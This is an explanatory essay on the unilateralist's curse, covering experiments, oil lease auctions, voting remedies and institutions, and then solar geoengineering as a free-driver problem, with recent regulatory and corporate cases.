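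If half the group acts on their own signals, most of the benefit of other people's care is lost. When eight of the fifteen researchers do this, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful result is 90%, even if the other seven never publish anything. Careful members can avoid adding to the risk, but they cannot reduce the risk from the naive members.

An actor who sees that nineteen others have considered a step and refused it is in the same position as the participants who saw the votes first. An actor who has to imagine those refusals has a harder task, and this is the usual situation when work is secret or nobody knows who else could act. Making refusals visible might therefore do more good than teaching people the theory.

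### What oil companies do

Bidders in laboratory auctions make the same mistake as the voters. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin (2009), participants made an offer for a card that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 119. If the offer was at least the card's value, they received one and a half times that value, minus the offer. An offer of 20 wins the card only when it is worth 20, and makes a small profit. An offer of 119 always wins the card but loses money on average, yet about half of the participants chose it.

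Experienced firms do better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied US government auctions of oil and gas leases off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Companies could survey the seabed but not drill before bidding, so they often formed very different opinions of the same tract. The study covers 1,260 tracts and focuses on the twelve firms and consortia that bid most often. Production records up to 1991 show roughly what each tract was worth.

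Winning a tract was indeed bad news about its value. Hendricks and colleagues compared the tracts that firms won with a given bid to all the tracts on which firms bid that amount. The tracts won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million where there were six or fewer potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were more (in 1982 dollars). The gap was larger where competition was stronger, as the theory predicts.

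Most of the large firms allowed for the bad news implied by winning. On the more competitive tracts, they bid about a third of the average eventual value of tracts won at that price. Their profits per tract were about the same whether competition was strong or weak, whereas firms that ignored the bad news would have earned much less where competition was strong. Hendricks and colleagues also tested a model in which firms ignore it, and rejected the model for both groups of tracts. However, on the less competitive tracts, the firms tended to overestimate the value of the leases that attracted high bids.

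Oil companies had advantages that few actors in a unilateralist situation have. They employed specialists, bid on hundreds of tracts, and eventually learned from drilling where they had been wrong. In the jar experiment, feedback more than doubled the success rate. Somebody deciding whether to release a new organism may face that choice only once, and may learn that the release was a mistake only after the damage has begun.

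Texaco was an exception in the auctions. It failed to allow for the winner's curse and, at every level of bid, offered more than the tracts were worth on average. Only Texaco bore the loss, but if the twelve firms had been deciding whether to take a step that affected all of them, one firm with Texaco's judgement could have been enough to make it happen.

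## How can a group restrain its most permissive member, and should it?

Careful members of a group cannot make up for a naive one, so a remedy has to change how everyone who could act decides. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to take or block a step on their own, by just enough that the group could expect to be free of the curse's bias if everyone in such situations did the same.

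The principle sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. It does not forbid acting alone. Whether a decision complies depends on what people could expect beforehand, so one bad outcome does not prove that somebody broke the principle.

### Three ways to comply

The most obvious method is for everyone who could act to share their data and reasoning, in the hope that they will then agree. This can be slow and expensive, and the people involved may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They cannot consult many outsiders without revealing the discovery. People also often still disagree after hearing all the evidence and discussing it at length.

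In the second method, each actor adjusts their own belief by reasoning about the case in which their choice decides the outcome. Most people in experiments fail to do this.

The third method restricts members' actions but not their beliefs. A member who thinks the step is good can keep believing that and arguing for it, but lets the group, or somebody the group has chosen, decide whether to take it. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". This method has an advantage over mutual adjustment, because a group learns more from five independent opinions than from five that have already converged.

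### What five actors gain from each rule

Many rules of deference would remove the bias, even arbitrary ones. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. If that person is no more inclined to act than to hold back, the group won't be either.

They compare this rule with five other ways of deciding, for five actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results under their assumptions. The last column is an average over many steps whose values follow a bell curve centred on zero, so good and harmful steps are equally common.

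| How the five decide | Average result, step worth −1 | Average result, step worth +1 | Average over all steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts on their own estimate | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary member decides | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Each waits for a higher estimate | −0.08 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| All pool their estimates | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
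| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When any of five well-meaning people can act without the others' agreement, the group does worse than if one of them decided for everyone. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide avoids that loss, but it ignores what the other four know and gives no protection if the chosen person is biased. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that many people would accept such a rule.

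A majority vote does nearly as well as pooling everybody's estimates, even though it records only whether each person is in favour, not how strongly. The result follows the middle opinion, so one wildly optimistic member cannot change it. People are also used to voting. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that actors in a unilateralist situation promote a vote among those able to take the step, accept the result and encourage others to do so.

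Another rule is to obey existing laws and customs wherever doing so would remove the bias. It has no fixed place in the table because the result depends on how the institution decides. A regulator with one responsible official resembles letting an arbitrary member decide, while a committee that votes resembles majority rule. People may accept this rule more easily than a new one, but it can mean deferring to a biased official, and there may be no institution to obey.

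Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who cannot communicate imagine the vote instead. Each acts only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would be in favour. If everyone predicts the others' views accurately, the result is the same as a real vote.

Imagining how the group would vote requires some basis for predicting the others' views. In the five-actor model, each person knows only their own estimate, and someone who finds the step good should guess that most of the others probably do too, so imagining the vote would change nothing. The rule helps only people who have some separate knowledge of what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues accept a version of this point when they write that the most optimistic actors must realise that they are optimistic.

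Imagining a vote leaves a substantial risk even when people know each other's opinions fairly well. If the five can each predict the group's average opinion with an error half as large as the error in their own estimates, the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 is about 22%, compared with 58% if each acts on their own estimate and 3% if they actually vote. Each person imagines the vote separately, so the one who most overestimates the support for the step can still act.

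Researchers do misjudge their colleagues' opinions. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers who study how computers process language whether they agreed with various statements, and what share of the others would agree. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, and greatly underestimated how many wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences. A researcher who imagined a vote on either question could easily have got the result wrong, even though people in the field meet and read one another's work all the time.

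*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a smaller survey of 67 experts on the prospect of computer systems with subjective experience, found a smaller error. On one question, specialists guessed that their peers' median answer was 42%. It was 50.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An imagined vote is probably most reliable in a small community that has recently surveyed its members, although such a community could usually hold a real vote.

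A group can also reduce the number of people able to act, which Baldava describes as one of the main remedies that Lewis and colleagues suggest. Unlike the other remedies, this works even against people who do not intend to defer to anyone, provided they are among those who lose the ability to act.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues define the electorate as the people able to take the step, mainly because they are often easy to identify. They think this definition can include too many people or too few.

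A vote among only the actors capable of taking a step may be too narrow. If two of three capable actors favour the step but millions of people who would have to live with the consequences oppose it, a two-to-one vote seems a poor reason to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge.

Limiting the vote to capable actors can also bias the result, because it excludes people who could have acquired the ability to take the step but decided early on that it was a bad idea. In a group of twenty, about three will wrongly judge a step worth −1 to be beneficial. If only those three build the equipment, a vote among capable actors will be three to none in favour, although the original group was seventeen to three against. The vote should most include the judgement of the people who gave up the ability. Excluding them also penalises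 restraint, since a government that wants a vote would have to build the equipment first.

Outsiders may lack information, however. Someone who does not know how to make an airborne form of HIV cannot fully judge whether publishing the method would be dangerous, and explaining it to them would amount to publishing it. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine how people who knew the secret would vote on releasing it to a world that did not. This avoids the leak, but the decision again depends on the experts, who have to guess how others would vote.

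A vote may also include too many voters. Four of five countries might agree to abide by a vote on a climate project, while the fifth wants to vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think that letting the fifth country influence the others may be unfair, since it is not making the same sacrifice, and that excluding it could encourage countries to accept the results of such votes.

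If one of the five countries won't accept the result of a vote, excluding it from the vote doesn't change what happens in the model. If that country favours the step, it acts anyway. If it opposes the step, three of the other four must be in favour for the step to go ahead, whether or not it votes. The risk that a step worth −1 goes ahead is 17% either way, compared with 3% if all five accept the result. The case for excluding the country therefore depends entirely on fairness and incentives.

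### Why national law moves the problem up to states

Laws often prevent people from acting alone by requiring a democratic decision or giving the authority to a particular official. But a national law binds only people within its jurisdiction. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, if everyone obeys their own country's law, the countries themselves are in a unilateralist situation, and the one with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

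The remaining risk depends on how many countries there are and how well each decides. Suppose twenty countries each have a panel of five experts decide by majority vote whether to permit a step worth −1, and each panel wrongly permits it 3% of the time. If the panels' errors are independent, the chance that at least one country permits the step is 47%. This is a large improvement, because if the hundred experts could each act alone, at least one would almost certainly go ahead. But a government that looked only at its own procedure would put the risk at 3%.

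Better national panels would reduce the risk further, but they cannot help if one country has no panel, or has one whose members value the step differently. A company or laboratory refused permission at home may also be able to move to the most permissive country. In the model, a vote among the countries would solve the problem if all of them accepted the result.

Professional norms can sometimes cross borders more easily than laws. In 2003, after two studies that some people feared might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on whether to publish them. American microbiologists had gone further in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. They held off until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California,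 produced guidelines. In both cases, people who could each have gone ahead alone created a new procedure, though no law required them to.

### When the permissive act is speech

The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the principle to people who want to protect AI systems that may be capable of suffering. It describes ten hypothetical organisations, all sincere and each right 90% of the time about difficult strategic questions. AI companies announce a new kind of system that is more likely than earlier ones to deserve moral concern, and each organisation considers whether to turn the issue into a national political fight. Waiting would give the science time to develop and probably lead to better policy, but that policy might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Nine correctly decide to wait, and the tenth starts the fight.

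With these figures, the chance that all ten hold back from a harmful campaign is only 35%. In the essay's example, internal criticism of each plan cuts the error rate from 10% to 7%, and criticism from other organisations cuts it to 3%, which raises the chance that all ten hold back to 74%. These reductions are illustrative, but the calculation shows that a modest improvement in each organisation's judgement can make a large difference to the group.

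It also describes a case in which no organisation can start a movement alone but any two can. If ten organisations each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least two do so is 26%, compared with 65% for at least one. With twenty organisations, the chance that at least two do so rises to 61%, so needing a partner gives only temporary protection in a growing field.

Unilateral action is worse in advocacy than in the basic model, because the value of a campaign depends on who runs it. An organisation with poor judgement is more likely both to launch a harmful campaign and to run it badly. The essay adds that people tend to overrate their own ideas, and suggests that anyone with a new idea for a campaign should ask whether others have already thought of it and, if so, why they have not acted on it.

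Shared aims also make bargaining possible. One organisation may want to start a mass movement and another may want to lobby Congress, but the two may agree that doing both at once would be worse than patient technical work. They can then settle on the technical work, even though neither has persuaded the other.

Real advocates may not share their aims closely enough. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, and about whether a moratorium on creating them until 2040 would help. Some of the disagreement about campaigning may therefore be about values, in which case another group's refusal would be weaker evidence of a mistake.

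Speech also differs from releasing an organism because a campaign needs an audience, and one organisation can try to politicise an issue without anyone paying attention. A rule against speaking too soon also restricts the debate through which a movement discovers its errors. Advocates can limit this restriction by discussing the strategy freely among themselves and deferring only on whether to launch the campaign.

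### What history says about mavericks

Many people whom later generations admire acted against the prevailing view. Galileo argued that the Earth moves round the Sun despite the Catholic Church's opposition. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands when most physicians saw no reason to. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. These admired cases are not enough to show that unilateral action is mostly good, or that a principle against it would mainly slow progress.

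In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to require Galileo to obey the Church, though in a note they question whether many others could have done what Galileo did and whether everyone involved was pursuing the common good. They leave Galileo out of the published version but still concede that following the principle throughout history might not have made things better.

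Several famous cases are poor tests of the principle. Galileo and the Church disagreed about authority as well as astronomy, so they did not fully share aims. Hospitals could easily have abandoned handwashing if it had failed.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies. People may remember unilateral successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more dramatic. Past scholars may have deferred so much to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The third reply, which appears only in the working paper, is that humanity may have been lucky. If all the separate gambles on science and innovation were really one large bet, humanity could have won it even though the bet was unwise.

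Luck is the weakest of these replies because it could explain away any record of success. The point about excessive deference is better, but it implies that removing the curse alone could make matters worse if people are still too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to wearing a nice new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

The five-actor model gives a rough standard for judging a record of unilateral action. If every step is worth either +1 or −1, letting anyone act works better than a majority vote only when about 95% of the steps people consider are good. If missing a good step is ten times as bad as taking a harmful one, and people misjudge both as often as before, the figure falls to 64%. If taking a harmful step is ten times as bad as missing a good one, it rises above 99%. Ordinary scientific ideas may well meet the 64% standard, since most bad ones do little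 damage and a few good ones are extremely valuable. A record of success with such ideas gives little support for acting alone where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Whistleblowers and cartels

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most other people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have stayed silent.

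Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include people outside the government, many of whom might have wanted the documents released. This is reasonable, since the public had to live with the policy and the people with clearance were partly judging their own conduct. But the public could not judge documents it had not seen, so Ellsberg would have had to guess how it would vote. A leaker who is convinced that the public needs to know will usually guess that it agrees. Including the public in an imagined vote would therefore allow a good whistleblower to act, but it would give much the same permission to an over-optimistic one. An independent body cleared to read the documents and able to order their release would be a better check, if the whistleblower could trust it.

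The working paper also describes how a principle of conformity could strengthen a harmful group. In its example, several mafia bosses have formed a cartel that any one of them can destroy by withdrawing. The rest of society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, but the principle would hold the cartel together. The principle is meant for people who seek the common good, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the bosses might believe they do. More generally, anything that helps a group coordinate makes it more powerful, which is good for outsiders only if the group's aims are good for them. The principle is therefore much easier to defend when the people who bear the consequences have a say in the decision.

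### Groups that are already timid

People may already defer enough without a conscious rule of conformity. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that the human tendency to follow the group, which looks excessive when someone is reasoning alone, could be about right in unilateralist situations. If so, someone who added such a rule would correct twice for the same problem.

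The experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that instinct is usually not enough to stop people from acting too readily. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Participants often acted when the step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked worthwhile. The tendency to act was usually stronger, and the fear of responsibility reduced the excess only when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

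That is somewhat reassuring for decisions that only a handful of governments can make. It also suggests that voting may have a drawback, because no voter is solely responsible for the result. However, players in the games decided in private, whereas a scientist or official who acts alone may face disapproval from colleagues. Real groups could therefore be more timid than the experiments suggest.

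The theoretical paper *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) explains how such timidity can sustain itself. A settled routine is useful until conditions change, and then the group needs somebody who can recognise that the routine has failed. But colleagues see only that a person is questioning the routine, not why. If they respond by withdrawing their cooperation, and everyone expects this, people stop questioning, even if no one is hostile to dissent. In other circumstances, the same desire for approval can support a culture of questioning.

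A group that punishes unilateral action may also discourage the dissent that makes its votes informative, which is a problem for the advice to comply in action and defy in thought. A secret ballot would help, since it lets people disagree without their colleagues knowing. It would also help to specify clearly which actions need the group's consent and leave everything else open to argument.

### What institutions already prevent

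Armstrong accepts the theory of the curse but thinks that existing safeguards, like those in drug development, already contain much of the danger, so people do not need to be perfectly rational for the results to be tolerable. Markets encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless and that usually are. The curse gives each entrepreneur reason to doubt their idea, but it is a poor argument against entrepreneurship, because society benefits from the few who succeed.

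This objection narrows the principle more than it refutes it, since obeying effective institutions is already one way to comply with it. The principle still matters where such institutions are missing, as they were when leaded petrol was introduced. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect or control pollution. Nobody was likely to catch a designer's mistake, so the designer should have taken much more care.

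By the same reasoning, large technology companies have more responsibility than small ones. A large company can release a product to a huge number of people, and if it is popular but harms some of them, governments may find it hard to withdraw. They can more easily deal with a small company's product after its release. Armstrong describes future AI as a new, under-regulated technology with a risk of rare but extreme disaster, and so thinks its developers need to be especially cautious.

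Armstrong is less worried about a single city trying to cool the planet, even though many cities could probably afford it. Experience with pollution suggests that long international negotiations would come first, and would continue until every powerful actor at least grudgingly agreed. Those actors would overrule weaker objectors. This process can restrain a city, but it offers much less protection if the most permissive actor is one of the powerful ones.

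## Could one country set the climate for everyone?

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most plausible method is for aircraft to release sulphur in the stratosphere. This would work quickly, just as sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo quickly cooled the surface by about half a degree. But it removes no carbon dioxide, so the warming would return if the releases stopped.

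Solar geoengineering is also cheap. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) puts the cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year, which a major economy could still afford.

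The economist Weitzman used the term *free driver* for an actor who can cheaply impose its preferred level of cooling on everyone. The term plays on *free rider*, which describes a country that leaves emissions cuts to others because they are expensive and benefit everyone. When every country does this, the world cuts too little. Cooling costs so little that the country wanting the most can supply all of it, so the likely problem is too much cooling.

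### A conflict of preferences

In Weitzman's model, each country has an ideal amount of cooling, and no country can remove what another has added. Any country that wants more cooling adds it, so the total rises to the highest ideal and every other country gets more cooling than it wants.

The unilateralist's curse looks similar, but it depends on somebody making a mistake, whereas a free driver may be entirely right about its own interest. If Bangladesh is losing land to the sea and wants strong cooling, objections from a country with cold winters are not evidence that Bangladesh is mistaken. Bangladesh would not become more cautious by considering the case where its choice is decisive, or by sharing all the data.

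A real decision could easily involve both problems. A government might want more cooling than its neighbours do and also misjudge how much is good for its own people, because the side effects on rainfall and the ozone layer are poorly understood.

### Six teams and one thermostat

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the free-driver theory in a laboratory game that left out error altogether. They recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, each standing for a country. The instructions never mentioned climate. In each round, every team received 150 tokens and chose how many units to "produce", which represented cooling. Each unit cost the team 4 tokens. The team also lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the total produced by all teams, G, differed from the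 ideal total it had been assigned, G*. A team that produced g units therefore earned

150 − 4|g| − 10|G − G*|

The teams played ten rounds in pairs, then fifteen in groups of six. In each group of six, two teams had an ideal of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. Everyone knew all the ideals and payoffs.

For a team with an ideal total of 10, each additional unit costs 4 tokens and saves 10, so it earns more by continuing until the total reaches 10. The other teams then have no reason to produce anything. The six teams together earn the most, 716 tokens, when the total is 6. At a total of 10 they earn 620, or 87% of the maximum.

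The students behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. The average total was 9.8, which is 63% above the efficient level, and teams with an ideal of 10 supplied 86% of that total. Groups earned 82% of the maximum. Teams with an ideal of 10 earned an average of 115 tokens a round, compared with 109 for those with an ideal of 6 and 70 for those with an ideal of 2.

Too much cooling was still better than none. With the same payoffs, a group that produced no cooling would have earned 540 tokens, or 75% of the maximum. Only the teams with an ideal of 2 would have gained from a complete ban, earning 130 tokens instead of 70. The teams in the middle did better with the free drivers than they would have with no cooling.

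In half of the groups, teams could also produce negative amounts after the first five rounds. This represented *counter-geoengineering*, in which a country counteracts the cooling by technical means, for example with a warming agent (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018, *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*). In theory, the teams with the highest and lowest ideals should push in opposite directions as hard as the rules allow, while the middle teams bring the total to 6. The temperature would be right, but the wasted effort would reduce earnings to 67% of the maximum.

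The average total in these groups of six was indeed 5.97. Yet they earned only 34% of the maximum, less than half of what they would have made by doing nothing. The total varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, at or below zero in about 23%, and at 15 or more in about 16%. These misses cost the groups 44% of the maximum, twice as much as the wasted effort did. Abatayo and colleagues think teams avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation, which made the total harder to predict.

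All three kinds of team earned less when this option was available. Those with an ideal of 10 did worst, making 23 tokens a round, compared with 33 for those with an ideal of 2 and 67 for those in the middle. Earnings also became more unequal. The Gini index, which is zero when everyone earns the same, reached 0.31, higher than the theoretical predictions of 0.25 with counter-geoengineering and 0.13 without it.

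Governments would probably do better than the teams, because they can talk to one another and the teams could not. With only two teams, the loss from misses was just 8% of the maximum. Still, the experiment is good evidence that letting everyone undo a step can do more damage than the step.

### How much too much?

The payoffs in the game were invented, so they cannot show how large the real excess would be. *Quantifying Non-cooperative Climate Engineering* (Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) estimates it using a model of the climate and the world economy with thirteen regions. In the model, solar geoengineering becomes available in 2050. When each region pursues its own interest, the world uses eight times as much solar geoengineering as when the regions maximise their joint welfare.

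| Outcome | Regions cooperate | Regions act separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming by 2100 without solar geoengineering | 2.8°C | 3.5°C |
| Warming by 2100 with it | 2.4°C | 1.1°C |
| Loss of world output without it | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Loss of world output with it | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Emmerling and Tavoni find that free driving leaves the world slightly worse off than having no solar geoengineering, unlike in the laboratory, because they include side effects that harm every region. They call the size of these effects "profoundly uncertain" and had to assume a figure, so the finding that the world would use too much solar geoengineering is more secure than the finding that it would be better off with none.

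Side effects are a second cause of excessive cooling. In a simpler version of the model, all countries are identical and want the same climate, but each considers only the harm that cooling does to itself. They still cool too much, and when cooling is cheap, the excess grows almost in proportion to the number of countries. Agreeing on an ideal temperature would therefore not be enough to prevent excessive cooling.

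In the full model, India, the rest of South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa do most of the cooling. They gain from it, while the other regions lose. They are also among the poorest regions and suffer most from warming, which makes it harder to condemn them for acting. Emmerling and Tavoni also cite a model by Millard-Ball in which a credible threat to cool the planet unilaterally strengthens cooperation on cutting emissions.

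### Voting on the temperature

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the level of cooling, with a larger share of votes needed to raise it than to lower it. Suppose each unit of cooling beyond a person's ideal causes that person a loss of λ, and each unit short of it causes a loss of 1 − λ. If too much cooling is more dangerous than too little, λ is above one half.

Now raise the level slightly. People who already have as much cooling as they want, a share F of the population, each lose λ. Everybody else gains 1 − λ. The increase is worthwhile if

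(1 − λ)(1 − F) > λF

which simplifies to F < 1 − λ. The best level is therefore the one at which a share 1 − λ of people want that much or less. A vote reaches the same level if an increase needs the support of a share λ of voters and a decrease needs only 1 − λ.

Weitzman suggested, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. An increase in cooling would then need three quarters of the votes and a decrease one quarter, with each country's votes in proportion to its population. Because cooling is cheap, the countries would not have to agree on how to share the cost, the problem that makes agreements on emissions so difficult.

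In the laboratory game, too much and too little reduced earnings equally, so the best rule would have been a simple majority, which gives the efficient total of 6. A three-quarters rule would have settled on 2, because only four of the six teams wanted more. That is much too cautious, but the group would still have earned 91% of the maximum, more than it earned when free drivers could act without a rule.

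Weitzman called the proposal almost surely naive, since countries have rarely agreed to be bound by international votes. The result also depends on everyone weighing too much cooling against too little in the same way. If votes were allocated by population, India and China, which each have more than a sixth of the world's people, could together block any increase, while the United States would have about 4% of the votes. A country that could cool the planet without permission would have little reason to accept such a small share.

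Letting a quarter of voters approve a decrease would also be dangerous if they could end a programme overnight. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports a warning from the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, that temperatures could rise rapidly if a programme stopped after hiding warming for decades. The rule would therefore also need to limit the speed of any reduction.

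### Rules that came without an accident

Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a large scale. The attempts so far have involved companies, and most used tiny amounts of material.

One of the earliest disputes was over fertilising the sea with iron, which makes plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, announced plans to do this in part of the Pacific. The following year, governments in the London Convention and London Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, adopted a non-binding resolution that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead. In 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the sea off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The resolution probably reflected what most governments and scientists thought, but it did not stop the one group that disagreed.

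In 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the restriction binding, although nobody had shown that the Canadian release did lasting damage. Work on stricter rules had begun before the release, so the release at most sped up that work. The amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the parties accept it, and by 2025 only a handful had done so.

Mexico reacted faster. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, released balloons there without the government's permission, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. In January 2023, within weeks of the first press reports, the government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The balloons posed no danger to the climate. The programme that Horton and colleagues consider would need at least a million tonnes of sulphur a year, which would take more than a hundred billion such balloons. Make Sunsets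 moved its launches to the United States, where, Young reports, it still sells "Cooling Credits".

Harvard researchers, by contrast, tried to obtain consent for SCoPEx, an experiment that would have released tiny quantities of particles to study how they behave. Harvard abandoned it in 2024 after years of controversy over governance and consent, while the less careful group continued its releases. Public opposition therefore changed who was doing the releases and may have reduced what anyone learned from them.

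Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is much better funded, with $75 million from investors. It is developing its own reflective particles and a system for spreading them from aircraft. It hopes governments will pay to use its technology, according to Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*. Its chief executive has said it will not deploy the technology until governments authorise it, Robinson Meyer reported in October 2025 for Heatmap, a climate news site. In May 2026 the company released papers on its previously secret work, according to SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*.

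Stardust's outdoor work is less clear. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* describes a plan to begin outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, but the company's chief executive told the German broadcaster DW that there would be none for now. He also told a reporter that the company had made "a few outdoor aerial checks", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In December 2026, Kushnir and three co-authors, one of them a Stardust founder, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

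Stardust cannot act as a free driver if it keeps its promise to wait for governments. But it could still raise the risk by selling a complete system to governments that could not have built one themselves.

Several American states have passed outright bans, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Some supporters believe in "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret spraying programme. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a group called The GeoFight that is using lawsuits and social media to spread opposition. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) that such beliefs are a poor reason to ban research. By November 2026, Alaska was moving towards permits with close oversight and away from what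 the federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls the "vogue for bans".

Rules on geoengineering have therefore tightened without any accident, after only an announced plan, an unauthorised release or a false rumour. However, the rules are strictest for small private releases and weakest for governments, which are much more capable of changing the climate. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, conclude that existing international law would only weakly constrain a state that acted alone.

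### Why has no state started?

The simplest reason is that the necessary aircraft don't exist. Horton and colleagues asked who could lower global temperatures by 1°C by 2050, a pace they consider unwise. It would take roughly a hundred to several hundred specialised planes able to carry heavy loads at very high altitude. Only about ten countries have the aerospace industry to build them. The manufacturers depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to help a private buyer those governments opposed.

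Building the fleet would not be enough if other countries strongly objected. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could continue despite such opposition. India, for example, imports many of its drug ingredients from China and relies on Russia for military equipment and spare parts, so China could put it under severe pressure.

This would reduce the number of countries able to act alone from ten to two, which would also lessen the unilateralist's curse itself. In the basic model, the risk that some country takes a harmful step with a value of −1 would fall from 82% to 29%.

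Horton and colleagues support their argument with cases from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and nearly a hundred other countries had joined by the time it took effect. Atmospheric testing eventually stopped, but France did not announce its switch to underground tests until 1974, and China continued atmospheric tests until 1980, seventeen years after the treaty was signed. If a country cooled the planet for that long against the wishes of both superpowers, few people would say the superpowers had prevented it.

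In another case, the American military wanted to put a belt of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt, but the United States launched the needles anyway in May 1963. Later that year, the two countries accepted a United Nations resolution that required states to consult others before such experiments but gave nobody a veto.

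Armstrong doubts that a lone city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections. The work on aircraft and power strengthens his conclusion about cities, since money is not the main obstacle. But the case of the needles suggests that objections might not stop the United States or China.

Small coalitions may also be a greater concern than a lone actor. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues modelled coalitions of up to four large countries. Each coalition included at least one of four powers: the United States, China, India and Brazil. Preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios suggest that a small coalition with the right members can do almost as well as the whole world acting together. When coalitions could choose where to release the sulphur, those centred between the equator and 15 degrees north did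 best. Coalitions with more than one of the four powers also tended to improve welfare, but that finding excludes pairings of the United States and China, the two countries best able to impose a programme on everyone else.

Andreoni and colleagues have not yet worked out which coalitions would last. A major power could leave and continue alone, so a coalition's moderate programme might not survive. Their results still weaken the assumption that the choice is between one defiant country and worldwide agreement. Three or four governments could negotiate patiently, as Armstrong expects, and still impose their decision on everyone else.

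No country has started a programme so far, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because none has had both the means and a pressing reason to start. Weitzman's free driver acts when it feels severely threatened by the climate, which may happen later. Interest is already growing. According to Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, two former officials said in September 2026 that American and European policymakers are considering the technology in private.

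Governments may also want geoengineering for reasons other than temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, thinks states and companies increasingly pursue it for strategic advantage, and Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, sees the United States and China beginning to treat it as a matter of national security. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* criticises most models for leaving out such motives. A government might then build the aircraft mainly because it feared a rival would, and the world would lose its main practical safeguard before any country had decided it wanted a cooler climate.

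## What happens when one laboratory goes ahead alone?

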